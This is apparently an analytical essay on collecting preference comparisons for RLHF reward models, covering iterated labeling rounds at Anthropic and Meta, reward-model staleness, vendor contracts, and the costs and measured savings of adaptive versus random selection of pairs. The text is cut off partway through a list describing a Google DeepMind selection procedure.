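*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant on live conversations. Labelers chose between two replies at each turn, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The researchers noticed that the reward model became less reliable at high scores, where it had little training data. A policy trained to earn high scores writes just the kind of response that the data lacked, so they had labelers talk to such policies and repeated a loop:

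1. Train the best policy possible and collect comparisons of its responses.
2. Add the new comparisons to all the earlier ones.
3. Train new reward models on the combined data.
4. Train new policies against those reward models, and start again.

They called this iterated online RLHF, but they trained new models in each iteration instead of updating one model continuously, so they were still collecting data in batches. They updated the models about once a week for roughly five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. The table lists these alongside the helpfulness data from earlier in the project.

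| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 74% |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of several responses | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy fell as the responses improved, because two good responses are harder to tell apart.

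A controlled test suggests that the newer data was worth collecting. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first source and another on about the same number, drawn equally from all three. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy. The test can't show how much the weekly rounds contributed, because another third of the mixture came from the second source and the labelers had probably improved as the project went on.

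The team worried that reinforcement learning would make a policy's responses too similar, so it deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. Labelers often compared replies from two policies, and the team could also tell from their choices which policy was better. It did not score pairs by how useful they would be for training.

Scoring candidates during a conversation can slow replies and raise labeling costs, as the second row of the table shows. The reward model usually scored 16 candidates for each reply. Labelers told Anthropic that models using this method responded more slowly, and the company raised the labelers' pay to compensate. A rule that picked replies for their information value would cause a similar delay.

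Anthropic's weekly rounds more likely reflect the time it took to train new reward models and policies than a vendor's delivery schedule, because Anthropic recruited its labelers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta used a similar routine on a much larger scale. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that labelers made 1,418,091 comparisons for the Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding labelers and they worked faster with practice. The last seven batches supplied 80% of the data.

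Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better their choice was. The team preferred pairs to other formats, such as long rankings, mainly because pairs let it collect the widest range of prompts.

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's responses change. They therefore collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses before training a new version. They trained five versions with human feedback over the project, so not every batch of comparisons was followed by a new version.

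The team kept the pairs varied by taking the two responses from different variants of the model and by varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Responses from two variants with different training are likely to differ more than two samples from one variant, so this can make labels more informative without any uncertainty estimate. The method adds almost no computation or delay, but it cannot direct labelers to the subjects where the reward model is weakest.

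After training a new version, the team sampled from both it and the previous version in the next batch. This tested the new version on fresh prompts at no extra cost.

People adapted whole batches of data to the policy's progress. Meta asked labelers to start with fairly simple prompts and gradually move to harder ones that would teach the model new skills. It also deliberately collected more long conversations. The average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

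#### A growing share of near-ties

As the policy improved, labelers rated more pairs as negligibly different or said they were unsure, and they rated fewer winners as significantly better. Touvron and colleagues explain that better models often produced two responses of equally high quality. The reward models also did worst on these close pairs.

| Labelers' rating of the winner | Helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness data | Safety model's accuracy on safety data |
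|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The averages in the last row imply that close pairs were common. In the safety data, accuracy was at least 76.3% on pairs in the top two rows and at least 55.3% on the others. Since the average was 64.5%, the top two rows held at most 44% of the pairs, and at least 56% of the winners were only slightly or negligibly better. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about a third for the helpfulness data.

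Near-ties probably made up an even larger share of the full dataset than of the test sets. They were most common in the late batches, which were also the largest, but the test sets included 1,000 comparisons from every batch regardless of its size.

Labels on close pairs still have some value, since the reward models were right about "slightly better" pairs more than 60% of the time. But accuracy of 55% on the closest pairs suggests that those labels were mostly noise or depended on distinctions that the reward model could not learn from more than a million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy.

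A team could use its labelers' time better if it recognized some of these pairs in advance, but a rule that simply favored pairs with predictions near 50% would make worse use of that time.

### Later reports still describe rounds

Meta kept the same routine for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new comparisons in each. After every round, Meta deployed several models and showed labelers responses from two of them. The models could differ in training data and methods, and some had particular strengths, such as writing code. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target remaining weaknesses.

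Meta also discarded some of its labels, training its reward models and policies only on pairs in which labelers had rated the preferred response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. Anthropic had likewise dropped comparisons with the weakest preference rating. If close pairs were as common in the Llama 3 data as in the Llama 2 test sets, Meta discarded at least a third of its comparisons.

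The prompts from those pairs could still be useful. Meta generated 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt from the labeling rounds, used the reward model to pick the best one and trained the policy to imitate it. But labelers had spent time reading and judging pairs that the team left out.

#### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024 the team retrained its reward model about once a month, each time adding a new batch of comparisons to the old ones. Labelers judged some replies in existing conversations and others in conversations they held with the model. The table shows the accuracy on each new batch, first for the previous reward model and then for the one trained with that batch.

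| New batch | Existing conversations: before and after retraining | Live conversations: before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| October 18 | 57.2%, 72.1% | 50.3%, 64.4% |
| November 18 | 55.7%, 72.5% | 51.0%, 62.8% |
| December 29 | 61.9%, 74.2% | 54.6%, 66.9% |

On live conversations, the month-old reward model did little better than chance. Noisy labels lower all of these accuracy figures, but they can't explain why accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points after retraining. Adding a new batch barely improved accuracy on earlier batches, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that each batch contained largely separate patterns of preference.

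Meta therefore needed to retrain regularly whether or not it selected comparisons adaptively. Adaptive selection adds only the cost of the extra rounds.

#### Selection after labeling

Nie and colleagues used algorithms to decide what labelers saw, mainly to keep the sample varied. They removed prompts that were close to others in meaning and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations. They also filtered pairs by the difference in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to judge by these features. They used reward scores to keep a suitable mix of easy and hard prompts, so a model's predictions influenced the sample somewhat, but they did not look for the comparisons that would teach the reward model most.

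The team was more selective about prompts for reinforcement learning. It generated several responses to each prompt and favored prompts whose responses received widely varying reward scores, which it took as a sign of difficulty. This spread differs from epistemic uncertainty, because scores can vary widely across responses even when the reward model has little uncertainty about each one.

Apple also selected prompts after collecting labels. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), labelers disagreed on about 20% to 30% of the company's preference data, usually when the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple trained a separate reward model to find prompts for which it expected people's rankings and ratings to be consistent, and used those prompts for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators' overall satisfaction was 1.3% to 2% higher with these prompts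 than with an earlier set.

Both companies report scoring prompts in bulk for a stage in which a reward model rates the responses and no labeler has to wait. A lack of suitable software therefore probably doesn't explain why they didn't select comparisons before labeling.

### What a vendor contract fixes

Companies often buy labels from vendors, which have their own schedules. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes a small contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks.

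The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They spend the early weeks on calibration. The buyer examines the labels, and both sides narrow down the goals and methods. The buyer usually throws away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the new data improve its model.

Buyers have little freedom to change the dates. Vendors schedule labelers weeks or months ahead, much as AI companies schedule their computing clusters. A buyer that needs specialists in mathematics or programming has to commit weeks in advance, and may be unable to postpone the work if it later decides it would be better to wait for a new policy.

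The buyer also needs a working training pipeline before labeling starts. Without one, the buyer takes a long time to learn whether the labels are useful and to tell the vendor what to change, and the comparisons can become outdated in the meantime. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that, in the final weeks, have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they don't trust. Companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they never used in a final model.

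A vendor contract that fixes the dates and roughly how much work labelers will do makes it impractical to have them wait for an algorithm to choose each comparison. The buyer can still choose what goes into each delivery, and a week may be long enough to retrain a reward model and score candidates for the next batch.

The claim that contracts led companies to give up adaptive selection is an inference. It does not appear in Lambert's account or in the papers from Anthropic and Meta. Lambert's account also describes one small contract in a fast-changing market, and larger contracts can work quite differently.

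Rounds can be slow for other reasons too. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system whose models took three months to update using spreadsheets, labeling software and human review. The company then had 40 support agents each label about 11 cases a day as part of their normal work. Together they label around 440 cases a day, and they have other work to do while a model trains.

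### Where selection could still fit

The opportunities depend largely on who writes the prompts. If labelers judge replies in existing conversations, as they did for part of *CharacterFlywheel*, a team can prepare a week's work in advance. It can generate several responses to each prompt, remove near-duplicates and likely ties, and send labelers the pairs the reward model would learn most from. Labelers would see the same screen as before and not have to wait.

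In a live conversation, the labeler writes the prompt, so the team can't score it beforehand. The system could generate several replies and choose which two to show, but this would cause a delay, and Anthropic had to pay its labelers more for that kind of delay.

A team could also choose which policies to compare or which subjects to include in the next week's instructions. If the reward model did badly on legal questions in the last batch, the team could ask for more of them. Meta adjusted its prompts in a similar way, apparently by human judgment. Measuring the reward model's error rate on each subject would make these choices more systematic without requiring an ensemble.

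The first delivery is the worst time to select comparisons, because labelers are still learning the task and the reward model has been trained on few or no comparisons of the current policy's responses. A random first batch gives the team a sample for checking label quality and a baseline for judging later selections.

### What one extra round costs

A team might want to retrain more often than planned so that each choice of comparisons to label takes account of recent labels. Each extra round adds costs, including computing, checks, staff time and any time labelers spend waiting.

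Retraining the reward model may be one of the smaller expenses. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. A Llama 2 comparison had about 1,600 tokens, counting the conversation once with each response. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over 100,000 such comparisons therefore takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 150 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $300, or $1,500 for an ensemble of five.

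The team does not have to retrain the policy in every extra round, which saves time. For the largest Llama 2 model, Touvron and colleagues ran the main reinforcement learning algorithm for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total.

Generating and scoring candidates adds a cost for every label. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a cost of about 1 to 2 cents per comparison to generate conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model and judge them with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that price, a rough estimate for considering 16 candidate pairs per label is 16 to 31 cents, and larger models would cost more.

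Engineers also need to check the new reward model and the new labels before using them to choose the next batch. *CharacterFlywheel* shows why a team should not rely on the reward model alone. In comparisons with the previous version on user prompts, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in a week-long test with real users, one of Meta's two main engagement measures barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. An extra round that changes only the reward model needs lighter checks, but a day of an engineer's time could still cost $1,000.

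Paying labelers while they wait can cost more than everything else. If 100 people earn $20 an hour, a three-hour pause costs $6,000. Meta's labelers averaged 1,000 comparisons every 40 minutes on the last Llama 2 batch, counting nights and weekends. Retraining after every 1,000 comparisons would have required about 1,400 retrainings over the whole project.

A team can keep labelers busy with a queue of comparisons, as OpenAI did in 2019, but they then label comparisons selected with an older reward model.

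### When selection pays for itself

Suppose a team would need N random labels, at a price of c each, to reach a certain quality. With adaptive selection it needs N/g, where g is the saving factor. A factor of 1 means that selection does not help, and a factor of 2 means that it halves the number of labels. Random labels cost Nc and the selected ones cost Nc/g. If selection requires E extra rounds at a cost of F each, it pays when

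Nc(1 − 1/g) > EF + S,

where S is the total cost of generating and scoring candidates.

Suppose the team would need 100,000 labels with random selection, at $5 each. The total would be $500,000, about the value of Lambert's small contract. The team has already planned six rounds, but with adaptive selection it would retrain after every 1,000 labels. These figures and the two saving factors below are all assumptions.

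- With g = 1.25, the team needs 80,000 labels and therefore 80 rounds, 74 more than planned. It saves $100,000 on labels, so each extra round must cost less than about $1,350.
- With g = 10, it needs 10,000 labels and 10 rounds, only four more than planned. It saves $450,000, so each extra round can cost up to $112,500.

These limits leave out S. They are far apart because a higher saving factor both saves more money and reduces the number of extra rounds that the savings have to cover.

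The result also depends on the price of a label. *Human or Synthetic?* estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on the labor costs of a 2022 project. The example uses $5 to allow for a vendor's charges, quality checks and slower work. Labels from specialists could cost far more, and the table uses an invented price of $50 for them.

| Price of a label | Limit per extra round, g = 1.25 | g = 2 | g = 10 |
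|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $410 | $1,700 | $34,000 |
| $5 | $1,350 | $5,700 | $112,500 |
| $50 | $13,500 | $57,000 | $1.1 million |

At $5 a label and g = 1.25, frequent retraining is hard to justify. Scoring candidates at 31 cents per label would cost about $25,000 in total and lower the limit to roughly $1,000 a round. Training an ensemble of five would use about $600 of that, because an average round would train on around 40,000 comparisons. The remaining $400 would have to cover checks, staff time and any waiting, but it is less than the cost of half an engineer's day.

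With g = 2, the limit after scoring is about $5,300. A highly automated system might stay below it, especially if it updated the reward model instead of retraining it from scratch. Paying 100 labelers to wait three hours would still exceed it.

The price of a label can also understate its value. If a vendor has no more mathematicians available that month, a team can't buy more labels at the usual rate, and selecting which comparisons to label may be the only way to get more from the available hours. Extra rounds are therefore most promising for specialist work, if the team can estimate uncertainty well enough in that subject.

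#### Using the rounds already planned

If the team selects comparisons only within its six planned rounds, E is zero and the cost of extra retraining disappears. With a scoring cost of s for each selected label, the condition becomes

g > 1 + s/c.

If scoring costs 31 cents and a label costs $5, g only has to be 1.06, which means saving about 6% of the labels. If a label costs $1.50, g has to be 1.21. An ensemble would raise the required g slightly, because the team would train five reward models in each planned round instead of one.

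Suppose the selection software also costs $75,000 to build. With g = 1.25, the team would save $100,000 on labels in the first $500,000 contract and spend $25,000 on scoring, so it would just break even. On a second contract of the same size, it would save $75,000.

The saving factor will probably be smaller when a team selects a whole round at once. With 80,000 labels split across six rounds, each round has more than 13,000 comparisons. Even a method such as *BatchBALD*, which limits redundancy, would have to choose them all from one set of estimates, while a system that retrains every 1,000 labels would update its estimates after each retraining.

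Retraining costs are a strong argument against choosing comparisons one at a time, and against retraining every thousand labels when the expected saving is small. They are a much weaker argument for choosing comparisons at random within planned rounds, because the team will retrain between rounds anyway.

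## Datasets that outlive the model they were collected for

Random comparisons may also stay useful for longer. Adaptive selection picks comparisons to fill the current gaps in one reward model. A team may replace that model within weeks, and the next one may have different gaps. Random comparisons are not tailored to any reward model, so they may be easier to reuse.

### One set of comparisons, many uses

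Stiennon and colleagues reused their 64,832 summary comparisons to train successive reward models and to measure how much additional labels or a larger model would help. All the comparisons concerned Reddit posts, but the resulting policies also wrote summaries of news articles that were almost as good as the human-written ones, with no extra training on news.

OpenAI published the comparisons, and other researchers used them to train their own models. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a Google model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts without collecting any new labels for training. They used OpenAI's comparisons to train a second model that ranked the Google model's summaries. Human raters preferred the Google model's summaries to those of OpenAI's much larger policy 66% of the time, but the advantage largely disappeared when the summaries were of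 similar length.

Meta began training Llama 2's reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than two-thirds of them from the StackExchange forums, while it waited for its own labels. It kept the public data in the mix once its own labels arrived, because the public data did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also trained a separate reward model on public data to check whether the policy was exploiting the main reward models, and found no sign that it was.

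Research on adaptive selection also depends on comparisons collected without a selection rule. Gleave and Irving tested their rules on OpenAI's summary comparisons. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, splitting the pool at random 50 times and using each rule to select pairs for labeling in batches of 50. This kind of simulation needs a label for every pair that any rule might select. If Anthropic had labeled only the pairs selected by one rule, many of the pairs selected by another would have no labels.

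### Why chosen comparisons give the wrong averages

Adaptively chosen comparisons don't represent the prompts that users send. Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday requests and 10% are math problems. If a selection rule assigns half of 1,000 labels to math, the dataset will contain 500 math comparisons, whereas a random sample would contain about 100.

| | Everyday requests | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
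| Share of users' prompts | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the chosen labels | 50% | 50% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Weight that corrects the average | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The reward model's accuracy is 78% on users' prompts but only 70% on the chosen comparisons, so a team that used those comparisons as a test set would underestimate its accuracy by 8 points. The same problem affects any other average over these comparisons, such as how often labelers prefer a new policy to the old one.

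Importance weighting corrects the average. Each label gets a weight equal to its group's share of users' prompts divided by its share of the labels. The corrected accuracy is

0.5 × 1.8 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 60% = 78%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a small number of everyday comparisons now has to represent most of the prompts. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise is

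effective number of labels = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective number of labels here is 610, so the team has paid for 1,000 labels but can measure accuracy only about as precisely as with 610 random ones. If the rule assigned 95% of the labels to math, each everyday comparison would need a weight of 18, and the effective number would fall to 62.

Weighting can also make an estimate more precise. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that the weighted average loss is exact if each item's chance of selection is proportional to the model's loss on it. Nobody can select this way in practice, because the losses are unknown before labeling. In the example, the most precise estimate of accuracy would come from using about 12% of the labels on math, but a rule meant to improve the reward model could easily use far more.

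The simple weights assume fixed chances of selection, but an adaptive rule changes them after every label, and each labeled item leaves the pool. For M labels from a pool of N items, Farquhar and colleagues give the label in position m the weight

1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q was the item's chance of selection at that moment. With random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

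The formula works only if every item has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the pair with the most ensemble disagreement gives every other pair a chance of zero, and weighting cannot make up for pairs the team never sampled. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, or turning the rule's scores into selection probabilities. The team would also have to save those probabilities with the labels, or later users could not calculate the weights.

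Earlier work had built such probabilities into the selection method itself. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) used weights to correct the bias and limited their variance, which made it possible to prove bounds on the number of labels needed. But *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) warns that a weighted sample still differs from a random one in important ways.

For training, the correction may not be worth making. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved linear regression but gave similar or slightly worse results with small neural networks that classified images. Neural networks tend to overfit, so their training loss is too low. Adaptive selection favors hard items, which raises the loss, and the two errors partly cancel. Large reward models that see each comparison only once may behave differently.

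The bias is therefore mainly a problem for measurement, and a team can avoid it without making the whole dataset random. In each round, the team could label 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons for a test set and choose the rest adaptively. An accuracy of 78% measured on that test set would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. In a round of 13,000 comparisons, the test set would take up less than 8% of the labels.

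### Labels chosen for one model, used by another

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether adaptively chosen labels help a different model. They worked with text classification, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. The test had four steps:

1. Hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal a random 2.5% of them.
2. Let one model repeatedly choose which labels to reveal next.
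3. Train another model, the successor, on the chosen items.
4. Compare it with the same type of model trained on an equal number of random items.

The experiments used four datasets, three types of model and three selection rules, including uncertainty sampling and a version of BALD. Accuracy was averaged over ten runs and measured after 10% and 20% of the labels had been revealed. Models trained on items they had selected themselves were more accurate than models trained on random items in 39 of 64 cases (60.9%). Successor models trained on items that a different model had selected did better than random in 48 of 128 cases (37.5%).

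In these counts, a win of 0.1 points is worth the same as a win of five points. The table shows how much the results varied, measured by accuracy after 20% of the labels. LSTMs and convolutional networks are types of neural network, and a support vector machine is a simpler classifier.

| Task and successor | Random items | Items the successor's own type chose | Items another type chose |
|---|---|---|---|
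| Movie reviews, LSTM | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.1% (support vector machine) |
| Types of question, convolutional network | 76.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% (LSTM) |
| Customer reviews, convolutional network | 74.1% | 74.9% | 65.2% (committee of LSTMs) |

A team can't easily predict which of these outcomes it will get. Lowell and colleagues point out that checking a selection rule takes a large random sample, which uses up the labels the rule was supposed to save. Their results were better for finding names of people, places and organizations in text, where the items the rule chose generally helped the successor model too.

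Those models came before large pretrained language models became standard. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues repeated the test with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are closer to today's reward models (*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, 2023). They tried 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule and pair of models, with 20 runs of each. Averaged over the whole labeling process, chosen items did significantly better than random ones in 40 combinations and significantly worse in 17. When the average excluded results from before the first 500 of 1,500 labels, the counts were 56 and 5.

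Selecting by entropy alone did significantly worse than random in 11 of 24 combinations, while BADGE, which selects uncertain items that also differ from one another, did so in only 2. A team that wants to reuse its labels can therefore reduce the risk by selecting for variety as well as uncertainty. But these were classification tasks with fairly clear answers, and the three models were much more alike than a company's successive reward models may be.

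*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides a more direct test on comparisons, although an AI judge supplied the labels. The researchers used an ensemble to select pairs, then trained a separate reward model and, with DPO, a policy on them. Under one rule, they selected the pairs about which the ensemble was most uncertain. The separate reward model gained 0.297 on a benchmark with these pairs and 0.278 with random pairs. The difference is just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. The policy gained 0.016 on average, against 0.046 with random pairs.

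Pairs chosen to reduce the ensemble's uncertainty were about as useful as random pairs for training another reward model, but worse for training a policy. Two other rules, which selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, beat random selection for both. They also remained among the best when the researchers trained policies with two other algorithms. Adaptively chosen data can evidently serve more than one purpose, depending on the selection rule. The experiment didn't test a successor from a different model family, because every reward model and policy in the evaluation started from the same language model.

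#### An adaptively chosen dataset that lasted

OpenAI published a dataset that it collected largely by adaptive selection. PRM800K, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), has about 800,000 labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions to math problems. For about 95% of the labels, the team had a model write many solutions, scored them with its current reward model and showed labelers the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) still treats PRM800K as a commonly available training set, so adaptive selection did not prevent years of reuse.

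PRM800K also shows how selection can distort an average. Only 14.2% of its solutions are correct, although 73.1% of the steps are. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* says this is partly because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. But OpenAI also deliberately searched for wrong solutions, so the 14.2% doesn't estimate how often its model solved the problems.

### Random comparisons also go out of date

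A comparison records a judgment of two particular responses, and later policies will write different ones. Random sampling doesn't prevent this. On live conversations with Meta's AI characters, a reward model did little better than chance after a month.

Meta found a similar weakness in public reward models when it developed Llama 2. A reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with labelers on 71.7% of OpenAI's summary comparisons but only 53.8% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Meta's helpfulness model reached 63.2% on the latter, where guessing would give 50%. Age explains only part of the gap, since the Open Assistant model also started from a different pretrained network, and Meta's comparisons covered different tasks and included many near-ties.

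How much this aging matters depends on how the data is used. Old comparisons can still help train a reward model when mixed with other data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two existing preference datasets. Combining the datasets gave better average accuracy than using either one alone, whichever language model they started from.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies that all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. With most reward models of at least moderate accuracy, the policy reached about 60. Scores were much lower if the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or if the two were trained on prompts from different collections. These mismatches mattered less when the reward model only had to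 pick the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, performance at this task correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.87.

Lambert, who co-wrote *RewardBench 2*, cites it as evidence that on-policy data are particularly important for RLHF. It supports that claim only indirectly, because the experiment varied the reward model's starting network and training data but did not compare new labels with old ones on the same prompts.

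Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. When its first reward model becomes unsuitable, a team that follows this advice can reuse its old comparisons to train a new one, starting from its own latest language model.

Training a policy directly on old comparisons is riskier, because the policy learns from responses that other models wrote. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's summaries, their Google model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that the unfamiliar responses in the old data were the cause. Training was stable when they instead used the old comparisons to train a ranking model, which then judged eight new summaries from the Google model.

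When scored by the ranking model, direct training did nearly as well if the team stopped it at the right point. Its summaries beat the human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with about 86% for the method using new summaries. The scores were probably biased toward the method that had used the ranking model to choose training examples.

Test sets also go out of date because developers tune their models to them. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark mostly from unpublished prompts, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Part of the drop came from a harder format, in which the model had to pick the one good response out of four instead of two. A random sample fairly tests a reward model on the prompts and policies it came from, but a team still needs new labels to test the model on a new policy's responses.

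The case for random sampling is stronger when the comparisons will stay in the training mix for years. If comparisons lose most of their value within a month, saving money on the current round may matter more than collecting data that suits a later reward model.

### Publication and the question of motive

NVIDIA's HelpSteer project has published two sets of human comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference adds preferences to an earlier set of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference covers a range of tasks and languages. The older collections also remain in use. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained and tested reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, along with HelpSteer3-Preference and the AI-labeled UltraFeedback.

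Lambert warns that the fine print in vendors' default contracts often prohibits companies from openly releasing the comparisons they buy. Such a clause does not necessarily stop a company from reusing the data internally.

It is only an inference that production teams sampled at random so they could reuse the data. Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Meta gave reuse as a reason for choosing individual comparisons at random. Lowell and colleagues argued that labeled data often outlive the models they were collected for, but they were writing about active learning in general. The wish to publish the data is an especially weak explanation for companies that keep their comparisons private.

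## How much adaptive selection saves when tested against random pairs

Whether random collection wastes money depends on how many random labels one well-chosen label can replace. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from adaptive selection. Teams that have tested newer methods since 2024 report results ranging from a loss to a tenfold saving. Their results differ partly because they compared selection with different alternatives and measured different things.

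### The first positive results

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested selection with DPO. Although DPO uses no separate reward model, it implies a score for every response:

implied score = β × log(π(response) / π₀(response)).

Here π is the probability that the current policy writes the response, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting policy, and β is a constant. Training minimizes the usual Bradley-Terry loss on these scores. With the team's value of β = 0.2, a response that has become 100 times as likely scores 0.92 points above one whose probability has not changed, which implies a 72% chance that a labeler would prefer it.

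The team trained two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarize Reddit posts. In each round, the model generated two responses to each of 2,000 to 4,000 random prompts, and GPT-4 labeled the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implied score. For the baseline, GPT-4 labeled 128 random pairs instead.

This rule is nearly the opposite of choosing toss-ups. It makes sense only if the policy is often confidently wrong, because a confident prediction produces a large gradient when the labeler disagrees. Muldrew and colleagues checked the chosen pairs and found many such mistakes.

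Selection raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points on average. On movie reviews, the policy beat the starting model 82% of the time with 256 selected pairs and 76% with 256 random pairs. With 768 pairs, the rates were 90% and 88%. On Reddit posts, 384 selected pairs gave a 58% win rate against human summaries, while 512 random pairs gave 56%. Selection made no difference in the first batch of 128 on either task, as expected, because every implied score is zero before training starts.

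Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported a much larger saving. Their policy, Google's Gemini Nano, stayed fixed and wrote 100 responses to each prompt. They trained only a reward model, in batches of 32 comparisons, and tested how good a response it could pick from 100 new ones. A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro supplied the labels instead of people. It was about as noisy as human labelers, since two labels on the same pair agreed only 62% of the time.

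The best rule, double Thompson sampling, used an ensemble of ten small networks. For each pair, it took the response that one randomly chosen network scored highest, then drew networks again until one scored a different response highest. Both responses therefore had some chance of being the best. Training the reward model on pairs chosen this way matched the result of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many labels.

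Choosing the pair with the most disagreement in the ensemble worked well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule kept requesting labels for responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

### Human labels and repeated prompts

Both of those trials used AI labelers, but Melo and colleagues used the human judgments in OpenAI's archive of summary comparisons. With adaptive selection, their reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random sampling to predict those judgments equally well. On news articles, which the training data did not include, it needed 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit posts was almost the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

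Part of this saving may come from a weak baseline. The archive's training pool has about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so random sampling repeatedly picked prompts it had already used. Melo and colleagues' method mostly chose new prompts until few were left. A company that collects one comparison for each new prompt avoids this repetition without any uncertainty estimate. The team found that both parts of their selection rule mattered, so the estimate did contribute, but such a company could save less than 33%.

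Plain BALD, which selects prompts without regard to variety, did no better than random sampling on Reddit posts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used a formula from the statistics of experimental design to build variety into the batch. For a reward model whose last layer adds up weighted features, the rule looks for the batch that maximizes

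det( Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ ),

where the sum runs over the pairs in the batch, p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and d is the difference between the two responses' features. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design.

Suppose there are two features and three candidate pairs, all toss-ups. The first two pairs both differ by 2 in the first feature only, and the third differs by 1 in the second feature only. A batch of the first two has a determinant of 0 because neither label provides information about the second feature. A batch of the first and third has a determinant of 0.25, so the rule ranks it higher. A rule based only on whether pairs are toss-ups would rate all three equally.

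Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, using features from three language models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters and labels from a public reward model. Two versions of the D-optimal rule gave the best and steadiest results, both for ranking responses and for picking the best of 500. They did better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. The reward model being trained was a small network on top of fixed features, so retraining took only a few minutes. The paper shows the gains as curves and gives no overall figure for the labels saved.

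Liu and colleagues point out that design methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model. Here, the rule takes both p and the features from the current model and treats only the last layer as uncertain. If the features miss something that labelers care about, the rule cannot account for it when selecting pairs.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

The strongest case for selection comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their Gemma policy, with 9 billion parameters, did as well after fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did after 200,000. The information-directed procedure that achieved this repeats a short loop:

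1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs.
3. The simulated labeler judges the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
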